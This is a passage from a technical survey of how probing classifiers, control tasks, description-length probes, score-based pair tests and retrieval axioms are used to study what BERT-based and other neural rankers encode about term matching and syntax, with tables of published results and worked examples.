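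A dual encoder, however, compares whole vectors rather than reading out the subject. *ALEE* (2026) tests embedding models with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of meaning, such as a negation, an antonym, a more general word or a swap of roles ("the dog bit the man", "the man bit the dog"). Every model failed on a fair number of pairs, and role swaps were about as hard as antonyms and more general words. The top models were older multilingual ones, so this does not directly contradict the probing results, but the two findings can both be true of one model. Suppose two sentences with swapped roles have the vectors (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2). A linear probe can separate them perfectly by the sign of the second number, but their cosine similarity is 0.92, so a query close to one will also be close to the other.

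Negation was consistently the easiest of the four changes in *ALEE*, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes it as something text encoders still struggle with. Both may be right, since *ALEE* compares negation only with three other difficult changes.

All these probes are limited to labels that the researcher chooses in advance. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) replaces the classifier with a language model that receives the embedding and a question and generates the answer, so the same readout can test for many kinds of information. Like the other probes, it measures what information can be extracted from the embedding.

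The link between what probes find and how models behave looks weak even for syntax, where probing has its longest history. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 general language models, none of them rankers, and found that the syntactic features recovered by probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of syntax. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) left probing out of their study of three cross-encoder rankers because its results are hard to link to a model's actual mechanisms.

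## What a probe's accuracy does and does not measure

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The probe might have memorised the labels, or needed a huge amount of training data to reach that score. Vectors from an untrained network might have given nearly the same score. The model might also never use the property the probe predicts. Researchers have a control for each possibility, but they developed most of these controls on general language models, not on rankers.

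### Random labels and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can succeed without detecting any grammatical information in the vectors. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to identify the word "walk" from its vector and assigns it the memorised tag "verb", whatever role the word has in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a probe can tag words by memorising them. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word in the corpus. For example, "walk" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

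The experiments used ELMo, a pre-BERT language model with two LSTM layers, and a corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags. The probes in this table take the output of ELMo's first layer as input.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags, but the largest beats the linear probe by more than 21 points on random tags. Its score of 97.3 on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe with that much capacity could have memorised most of the answers, though selectivity doesn't show whether it did. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help. Using fewer units, fewer training sentences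 or a penalty on large weights worked better, at least with the right settings.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would also help a probe predict the real tags. Fine-tuning for ranking might make words easier or harder to identify. When Fan and colleagues report changes of less than 0.2 points in part-of-speech accuracy, we can't tell whether the ranker's encoding of grammar changed or only how easily words can be identified.

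Some researchers do not accept selectivity as a guide to choosing probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table solves the control task optimally, so choosing for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had shown it to be the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, since the same linear probe scored 71.2 on random tags with the first layer and 65.2 with the second.

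Control tasks are harder to apply to rankers. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word recurs in the test data, but a query–passage pair normally doesn't. If researchers gave each pair its own random label, a probe would almost inevitably score at chance on new pairs. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), for example, emotion probes trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6 per cent, where chance was 10.0. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but not a shortcut that works on new data, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but for rankers the design of the random labels matters more than subtracting the control score.

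### Random weights and untuned models

Hewitt and Liang also probed an LSTM that nobody had trained, running on ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3 on real tags, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer. From accuracy alone, one might conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. (Its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 against 20.6.)

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran a similar comparison on seven tasks. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. The table below gives the accuracies for five of the tasks, and its last two columns are for the first layer.

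| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Type of syntactic link | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

On syntactic links, a probe scores 13.1 points higher with ELMo than with plain word vectors. It still gains 9.4 points when ELMo's layers have random weights, because those layers mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours and the probe can learn to use the mixture. Only the remaining 3.7 points are evidence that training the layers made a difference.

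Comparing a ranker with a randomly weighted model measures the effect of all its training, while comparing it with the same pretrained model before fine-tuning isolates the effect of training for ranking. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTM networks to judge whether one sentence entails another, then probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. The probe's accuracy was 82.48 per cent when the network started from pretrained word vectors and 61.40 per cent when it started from random ones, with chance at 50. Most of the margin over chance came from pretraining the word vectors rather than from the entailment task. A BERT-based ranker starts with whole pretrained layers, so there is a greater risk of crediting the ranking task with abilities that BERT already had.

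Researchers can also classify the text directly, without the model, as a baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 54.6 per cent, and the probe on the best layer reached 63.6 per cent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with text-only classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. On the original dataset, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, and the best text classifier scored 0.728. On prompts by other authors, the probes led by 0.03 to 0.20, so some of their advantage depended on the dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences.

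That requirement is hard to apply to BM25, because a baseline with the full text and the collection's statistics can compute the score exactly and would beat every probe. A sensible baseline has to use less information, for example only the number and rarity of the query's words.

Subtracting a baseline can also hide an ability. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for words with an unusual tag in the given sentence. A probe on that layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, because most words have their usual tag, although the layer contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes:

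$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Here *B* is the baseline vector, φ(*X*) is the layer's representation and 0 is a vector of zeros in its place. The layer is no longer penalized for lacking information that the probe already has from *B*. In RoBERTa, ordinary baselines had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the upper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already present in the word vectors decayed, while the part the model added from context persisted into deeper layers. Some of the steep fall that Cohen and colleagues found in their LSTM ranker could have the same cause. In a test for BM25, *B* could hold the query's length and the rarity of its words, and the difference would show what a layer adds about the passage.

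### Minimum description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov measure this difference by treating probing as a transmission problem, in which a sender who has the labels must transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations. Without a probe, the sender uses a uniform code, which takes log₂*K* bits per label in a task with *K* classes. With a probe, a label takes −log₂*p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. For example, a label takes 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9.

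The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the probe must enter the cost somehow. In the online code, both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive. The sender transmits a first block with the uniform code. Both sides train a probe on it and use that probe to encode the next block, then retrain on everything so far, and so on. The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

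where block *i* ends at label $t_i$, *x* and *y* are the representations and labels, *S* is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Compression compares this length with the uniform code for all *n* labels:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{n\log_2K}{L}$$

In an invented task with 1,000 labels in 10 classes, the uniform code uses 1,000 × log₂10, or 3,322 bits. The table compares two representations that allow equally good predictions by the last block, although the probe needs far fewer examples to find the pattern in one of them.

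| Labels | Training labels so far | Easy pattern, bits per label | Hard pattern, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.49 | 3.20 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 1.80 | 2.90 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Total bits | | 1,661 | 2,062 |
| Compression | | 2.00 | 1.61 |

A test at the end would rate the two representations the same, but the code for the first is about 400 bits shorter.

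Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's control task. With ELMo's plain word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. The online code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while the ranking by code length did not. A second method, the variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses description-length probes.

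Compression can mislead when researchers compare tasks, because the uniform code ignores how common each label is. If 90 per cent of the pairs have the same one of two labels, a code based only on these frequencies needs 0.47 bits per label and reaches a compression of 2.1 without using the model's representations. The formula also requires classes, so Wallat and colleagues divided BM25 scores into ten bins of equal size for their 2023 study. The code treats these bins as unordered, so it penalises a probe equally for putting its probability on a bin next to the correct one or on a bin at the far end of the scale.

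### Does a probe measure information at all?

Pimentel and colleagues object to restricting the probe in the first place. They hold that probing should estimate the mutual information between a property *T*, such as a word's tag, and its representation *R*. A probe can only give a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_{q}(T\mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the vector, and the last term is the average number of bits needed to encode the tags using the probe *q*. A better probe lowers that number and brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should therefore always pick the most accurate probe, however complex, and it makes no sense to ask whether the probe "learned the task" or found the information in the vectors.

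Pimentel and colleagues argue that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, and nothing about BERT. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from BERT's output. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. They also compared BERT with FastText's fixed word vectors in experiments. For English parts of speech, the probe reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with FastText. Across eleven languages, BERT did better than FastText on this task in only five, and its advantage on types of syntactic link was at most 12 per cent.

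Hewitt and colleagues reply with an example from encryption. An encrypted document and its plain version carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information allows unlimited work to break the code. Yet anyone who wants to know the topic would prefer the plain version. They therefore measure usable information, an idea from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which counts only what a chosen family of functions 𝒱 can extract:

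$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any function in 𝒱 can reach when predicting the labels *Y* without the representation, and the second is the lowest it can reach with the representation. If 𝒱 contains every function, the formula gives mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear probes, a layer can add usable information by making a property easier to predict linearly.

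The reply seems right to me if the goal is to understand a model, because the model's later layers are also limited in how they can extract information. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. They also disagree over controls, and proposed replacing random labels with control functions, which remove information from the representation. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is random.

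𝒱 still has to be chosen, and a ranker's architecture offers some guidance. A linear probe on a cross-encoder's final CLS vector can compute the same functions as a linear scoring layer. A dual encoder's inner product is more restricted than a probe with free weights. For the middle layers, no probe is such an obvious match, because the layers above them can perform complex operations.

### Encoded but not needed

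A property may have no effect on a model's output even if a probe can easily extract it. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues took a large collection of sentence pairs for the entailment task and kept only the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. These are the probe accuracies for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence.

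| Property | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with automatic rules that agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. But they also ran an artificial experiment without this weakness. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less well, which suggests that a network keeps irrelevant information when it has spare capacity.

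They tested networks much smaller than BERT and left newer architectures to future work. A ranker based on BERT has even more capacity, and it starts with everything BERT learned in pretraining. Fan and colleagues found only small changes on 14 tasks, which fits two explanations equally well. The ranker may need those abilities, or it may have kept them only because nothing in fine-tuning removed them.

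Researchers could repeat the experiment for ranking by fine-tuning BERT only on queries and passages without names, then probing it for names. This would show whether a ranker keeps an ability that its training doesn't require, but not whether an existing ranker uses that ability. Testing that would require intervening on the model. Interventions on language models have produced mixed evidence. Belinkov cites one study in which removing easily decoded properties did not necessarily harm the model much, and another in which models tended to rely on properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length.

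### A constructed example with BM25

The controls above can all miss a shortcut that is specific to ranking. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict the BM25 score of a query–passage pair. Query A has three passages with scores of 4, 6 and 8, and query B has three with scores of 20, 24 and 28. Query B's scores might be higher just because it contains more words, or rarer ones. The table shows the predictions of two imaginary probes.

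| Passage | BM25 score | Probe 1: query mean only | Probe 2: differences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| A2 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| A3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| B1 | 20 | 24 | 11 |
| B2 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| B3 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

The usual measure for such predictions is R², the share of the variance in the scores that the probe explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

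The six scores have a mean of 15, and their squared distances from it add up to 526. The squared errors of probe 1 add up to 40, so its R² is 1 − 40/526, or about 0.92, even though it gives all passages of a query the same score and can't distinguish better matches from worse ones. Probe 2 gets every difference between passages of the same query exactly right, and therefore their order too, but its squared errors add up to 486 and its R² is only 0.08.

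A ranker only has to order the passages for one query at a time, so adding the same amount to all their scores changes nothing. The remedy is to score the probe within each query. One way is to subtract each query's mean from both the true and the predicted scores before computing R²:

$$R^2_{\text{within}}=1-\frac{\sum_{q,i}\left[(y_{qi}-\bar y_q)-(\hat y_{qi}-\bar{\hat y}_q)\right]^2}{\sum_{q,i}(y_{qi}-\bar y_q)^2}$$

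Probe 1 now scores 0 and probe 2 scores 1. Another way to score a probe is to count how often it correctly orders two passages for the same query. Both methods need a test set with several passages per query, and the test queries should not appear in the probe's training data.

An ordinary random-label control would not reveal the problem with probe 1. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes such a control for probes that predict numbers. The paper permutes the targets across the whole dataset and reports how much lower the real probe's error is than the control's. A probe trained on permuted targets can do no better on new data than predicting the overall mean. With squared errors, probe 1's error would therefore be lower than the control's by the same 92 per cent.

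The control works if researchers shuffle the scores only among passages of the same query. Probe 1 would then do equally well on real and shuffled labels, and its selectivity would be zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

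Description length has the same limitation as R², because a query mean that is easy to read gives a short code. Wallat and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy over ten bins of BM25 scores, which also increases when a probe recognises high-scoring queries. Their comparison with untuned BERT removes part of the problem, since a probe on that model can use the same shortcut. The comparison would not help if fine-tuning had made the query's length or the rarity of its words easier to read.

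### Why low accuracy does not prove absence

A linear probe can miss a property that a vector clearly encodes. Suppose one number in the vector is positive if the query contains "chair" and negative if it doesn't, and a second number does the same for the passage. The two texts agree on "chair" when the signs match. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, although a network with one hidden layer could get all four. Hewitt and Liang found a milder version of this problem when they probed ELMo for each word's syntactic parent. Their simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and a network with two hidden layers reached 93.9, but both had low selectivity, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to syntax.

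Too little training data can have the same effect. In Pimentel and colleagues' results for Basque, BERT appeared to contain 2 per cent less information about parts of speech than FastText, which is impossible in theory if the words can be recovered from BERT's vectors. The probe had missed some of the information in BERT's larger vectors. Labels are another source of error. Wallat and colleagues used software to mark names in MS MARCO, so a probe's measured accuracy falls whenever the ranker's representation is right and the software is wrong.

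A low score means only that this probe, with this amount of data, could not extract the property at this point in the model. *Excess Separability* calls a negative result weak evidence that the property is absent. Researchers can strengthen that evidence by trying a larger probe, more data and other layers, and by checking that the probe succeeds on a model known to have the property.

### Controls in the studies of rankers

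Wallat and colleagues criticised two studies, one by Fan and colleagues and one by MacAvaney and colleagues, for using neither control tasks nor description length. The criticism is fair for Fan and colleagues, who discussed control tasks as related work but didn't use them. It doesn't fit MacAvaney and colleagues, who had no trained probe that could memorise the task. The table includes both studies, along with the other studies of retrieval and its underlying models that tested representations directly.

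| Study | Comparisons and controls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2018 | Random guessing, plain word vectors, the same network trained on the property | They tested each probe on its own training data |
| MacAvaney and colleagues, 2020 | Several rankers, including BM25, on the same pairs of texts | Scores don't show where or how a ranker computes them |
| Fan and colleagues, 2021 | Untuned BERT | Memorisation by the probe, ease of extraction |
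| Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues, 2023 | Chance, FastText, several language models | Distances can miss what a trained probe would find |
| Wallat and colleagues, 2023 | Untuned BERT, random weights, description length | BM25 bins don't separate the query's effect from the match |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | The model before and after each training step, random labels | No test of whether retrieval uses the properties |

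## Tests of term matching based on ranking scores

Pair tests only compare a ranker's scores for two documents that differ mainly in one characteristic, so they avoid the difficulties of trained probes. MacAvaney and colleagues used them to measure, among other things, how strongly rankers respond to the query's words.

### How the pair test works

In the published version of their study, which appeared in 2022, MacAvaney and colleagues give each sample an effect of +1, 0 or −1. If *R*(*q*,*d*) is the ranker's score for document *d*, then

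$$\mathrm{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The test result is the average effect over all samples. It is 1 if the ranker always clearly prefers the first document and −1 if it always clearly prefers the second.

The threshold δ removes differences too small to matter in a real ranking. Because every ranker scores on its own scale, each gets its own threshold. MacAvaney and colleagues had each ranker reorder the candidates of the 2019 TREC passage test, took the gaps between neighbouring scores in the top ten, and set δ to the median gap. Suppose a ranker's top ten scores are 9.4, 9.1, 8.9, 8.8, 8.3, 8.2, 7.8, 7.6, 7.5 and 7.1. (The real procedure uses many queries.) The nine gaps range from 0.1 to 0.5 and their median is 0.2. Here are five invented pairs in which the first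 passage contains more of the query's words than the second:

| Pair | More query words | Fewer query words | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 6.4 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | +0.1 | 0 |

The average is +0.2. Without the threshold, pairs 2 and 5 would count as positive and the average would be +0.6. Very different sets of effects can have the same average. One positive pair and four neutral ones would also give +0.2, but that ranker's scores would differ little within most pairs, while this ranker's scores differ strongly in both directions.

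### Matching passages on one characteristic

The measure-and-match tests apply this method to passages that human assessors have already graded. MacAvaney and colleagues measured four characteristics of each passage in the 2019 test. Relevance is the assessor's grade. Length is the number of words, excluding stop words such as "the" and "of". Term frequency is the number of times each query term occurs, also excluding stop words. Overlap is the share of the passage's words that are query terms. Each test holds one characteristic constant and varies another. A passage counts as having the higher term frequency only if at least one query term occurs more often in it and none occurs less often.

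The table gives the main results. BERT and T5, which is tested in two sizes, are cross-encoders. EPIC and ColBERT are built on BERT but process the query and the passage separately. EPIC turns each text into a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and ColBERT keeps a vector for every token. A positive number means the ranker gives a higher score to the passage with more of the varying characteristic, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

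| Varies | Held equal | BM25 | BERT | EPIC | T5-base | T5-large | ColBERT | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Length | +.40 | +.58 | +.54 | +.61 | +.66 | +.61 | 19,676 |
| Relevance | Term frequency | −.03 | +.34 | +.27 | +.43 | +.53 | +.47 | 31,619 |
| Relevance | Overlap | +.41 | +.55 | +.50 | +.61 | +.65 | +.60 | 4,762 |
| Length | Relevance | −.05 | −.01* | −.08 | +.01 | .00 | .00* | 515,401 |
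| Length | Term frequency | −.14 | −.09 | −.15 | +.01 | .00* | +.03* | 88,582 |
| Term frequency | Relevance | +.88 | +.41 | +.48 | +.38 | +.42 | +.39 | 303,058 |
| Term frequency | Length | +1.00 | +.54 | +.61 | +.51 | +.53 | +.53 | 19,770 |
| Overlap | Term frequency | +.88 | +.11 | +.17 | +.04 | +.06 | +.03* | 13,980 |

When term frequency is equal, BM25 cannot detect relevance, because its scores can then differ only because of passage length. The neural rankers still score the more relevant passage higher, and T5-large does so more clearly than T5-base. They must therefore use something other than word counts.

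The neural rankers also respond to word counts, though about half as strongly as BM25. With length held equal, every neural ranker in the table prefers the passage with more query terms, with scores between +.51 and +.61. Older neural rankers showed the same preference, but they appear only in the first version of MacAvaney and colleagues' paper, from 2020, which used a different set of queries to set the threshold. KNRM compares fixed vectors for the words of the query and the passage, and C-KNRM also compares short phrases. Both reacted to term frequency much as BERT did (+.55 and +.56, against +.54). With term frequency held equal, however, they hardly detected relevance (+.05 for KNRM and +.13 for C-KNRM, against +.34 for BERT). Going by these numbers, BERT responds to word counts about as much as the older rankers did, but is better at judging relevance by other means.

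Training for ranking may not be the main source of that ability. The published version includes SBERT, a dual encoder trained to judge sentence similarity rather than to rank. SBERT scored +.25 with term frequency held equal, close to EPIC's +.27.

These results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. The 31,619 pairs for relevance at equal term frequency come from 43 queries, or about 735 per query, and one passage can appear in many of them. A significance test that treats every pair as a separate observation will find almost any difference significant. The results on a second dataset, ANTIQUE, which has 200 queries and 33 judgements for each, are more reassuring. At equal term frequency, BM25 scored −.07, BERT and EPIC +.23, and T5-large +.46. MacAvaney and colleagues also trained BERT and EPIC five times each with different random seeds. The measure-and-match results had an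 average standard deviation of only about .035, much lower than in their tests with altered text.

### What else differs within a pair

Comparing passages that share one characteristic does not control for their other differences. For example, one test checks whether a ranker prefers higher term frequency among passages with the same relevance grade. The assessors had only four grades, so one "relevant" passage can be considerably more relevant than another, and the more relevant one will probably mention the query's terms more often. A ranker that ignored word counts but judged relevance more finely than the assessors would therefore still appear to prefer higher term frequency.

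A less obvious problem is that in 84 per cent of the pairs that test length at equal term frequency, neither passage can contain any query term. This follows from the table's pair counts. Overlap is the term count divided by the length, so two passages that contain the same query terms equally often but differ in length also differ in overlap, unless both contain none. Except for pairs without query terms, the tests of length and overlap at equal term frequency should therefore use the same pairs with the order reversed. The length test has 88,582 pairs and the overlap test only 13,980, so the difference must be pairs without query terms.

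BM25's results fit this exactly. BM25 gives both passages in such a pair a score of zero, so only the other 13,980 pairs can contribute to its average. An effect of .88 on those pairs, averaged over all 88,582 pairs, is .14, which matches the table. The same calculation for ANTIQUE gives .47, and the published figure is −.47. BM25's penalty for long passages changes the order in most pairs where there is any match to penalise, although in the first version MacAvaney and colleagues had explained the small length effect by saying that the penalty is often too weak to do so.

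The main result comes from the test of relevance at equal term frequency, which uses the same matching rule. It may therefore include many pairs in which neither passage contains a query term, though the table doesn't show how many. Judging such passages is a real ability that BM25 lacks, but it is different from judging which of two passages uses the query's words better. A future version of the test could easily report the two kinds of pairs separately.

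### Retrieval axioms

MacAvaney and colleagues set out to describe what rankers prefer, without deciding in advance what they ought to prefer. An older tradition starts from rules for how a good ranker should behave. According to *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025), researchers have used such rules, known as retrieval axioms, since 1994. The best-known one, TFC1, concerns a query with a single term *q* and two documents of equal length. If *c*(*q*,*D*) is the number of times the term occurs in document *D* and *S* is the ranker's score, then

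$$c(q,D_1)>c(q,D_2)\;\Rightarrow\;S(q,D_1)>S(q,D_2)$$

We can prove that a formula like BM25 satisfies a retrieval axiom (a rule for how to order documents) from the way its score rises with term frequency. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters, so *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (Rennings, Moraes and Hauff, 2019) turned four axioms into diagnostic datasets. It relaxed each axiom so that real queries and documents could satisfy its conditions, and collected the examples that did. It then counted how often a ranker put the documents in the prescribed order, which requires no relevance judgements.

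On WikiPassageQA, a question-answering dataset with over 4,000 questions, the neural rankers that did better on the diagnostic datasets also tended to retrieve better. But according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), two of the neural rankers, DRMM and aNMM, retrieved significantly better than BM25 and related classical formulas, even though the classical formulas obeyed the axioms more often than the neural rankers. Rennings also ran the tests on MS MARCO for his thesis, *Axiomatic Thinking in Neural IR*, and concluded that the four axioms did not always identify what makes a ranker effective on that dataset.

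In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2022, first presented in 2020), Câmara and Hauff extended the method to nine axioms and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the document data of the 2019 TREC track and compared it with query likelihood, a classical formula that, like BM25, works from word counts. DistilBERT ranked better, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263. The next table shows the percentage of examples in which each ranker followed each axiom. The "relevance" column shows how often the axiom's ordering of the documents agreed with the human judgements, among the examples that had them.

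| Axiom | Rule | Relevance | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | More occurrences of query terms raise the score | 91 | 99 | 61 |
| TFC2 | Each further occurrence adds less | 29 | 70 | 39 |
| M-TDC | Rarer query terms count for more | 82 | 88 | 51 |
| LNC1 | Additional non-query words do not raise the score | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LNC2 | Appending a copy of the document to itself does not lower the score | – | 100 | 0 |
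| TP | Query terms closer together raise the score | 18 | 39 | 41 |
| STMC1 | Words closer in meaning to the query raise the score | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| STMC2 | Exact matches count at least as much as related words | 63 | 70 | 51 |
| STMC3 | Words related to more of the query's terms raise the score | 35 | 70 | 51 |

DistilBERT is near 50 per cent, which is chance, on most of the axioms. For LNC2, the table gives 0 per cent and the text gives 6, but both figures mean that DistilBERT nearly always scored the duplicated document lower. Câmara and Hauff point out that this is defensible, because a second copy adds no information. They concluded that the existing axioms are not suitable for analysing BERT and that researchers need different ones.

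The conclusion holds for the axioms, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores word counts, because several of these scores reflect the axiom or the dataset more than the ranker. The document with its query terms closer together was more relevant in only 18 per cent of the judged examples, so a ranker that followed the proximity axiom would usually have been wrong. The relevance figures for TFC2 and M-TDC are based on 17 and 11 examples. The semantic axioms rely on similarity between fixed word vectors, and Câmara and Hauff suggest that BERT may use a different kind of similarity. When they split the queries into three groups by how many query words the relevant document contained, DistilBERT beat query likelihood in every group, and its lead was largest where the overlap was smallest. Matching by meaning would explain this, but none of the semantic axioms detected it.

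Any model would probably have scored 50 per cent on LNC1. It compares two documents with equal counts of the query terms, where some other word occurs once more in the second document than in the first. Real documents with equal counts nearly always meet this condition in either order, because each contains some word that the other lacks. If Câmara and Hauff applied the definition as they wrote it, the prescribed order was arbitrary, which would also explain why the dataset has 14.5 million examples and why query likelihood did no better than DistilBERT.

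TFC1 corresponds to a test by MacAvaney and colleagues in which term frequency varies and length is equal. On their scale, following the axiom in 61 per cent of cases and breaking it in 39 would score +.22, while their own BERT ranker scored +.54. Part of this gap may arise because the adapted axiom covers every word of the query, including "what" and "is" in "what is a flail chest". An additional "is" is no reason to rank a document higher, and MacAvaney and colleagues left such words out. Document length may also matter. The web documents averaged 1,085 words and DistilBERT processed only the first 512 tokens, so if Câmara and Hauff counted terms in the whole document, some of the additional occurrences were in text that was never given to the ranker. BERT most likely has a moderate preference for passages with more of the query's content words, but not one strong enough to hold as a rule.

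Researchers still use axioms as a diagnostic tool. Anand and colleagues mention a software library with 25 of them, and *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) examines whether several axioms acting together can explain a neural ranking. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) applies the library to a collection of arguments on which BM25 retrieves better than neural models. BM25 agreed most with the term-frequency axioms, which the neural models broke more often, while the neural models did better on STMC1 and STMC2. On this collection, agreement with the term-frequency axioms went together with better retrieval. Câmara and Hauff had found the reverse, so the usefulness of an axiom seems to depend on the collection.

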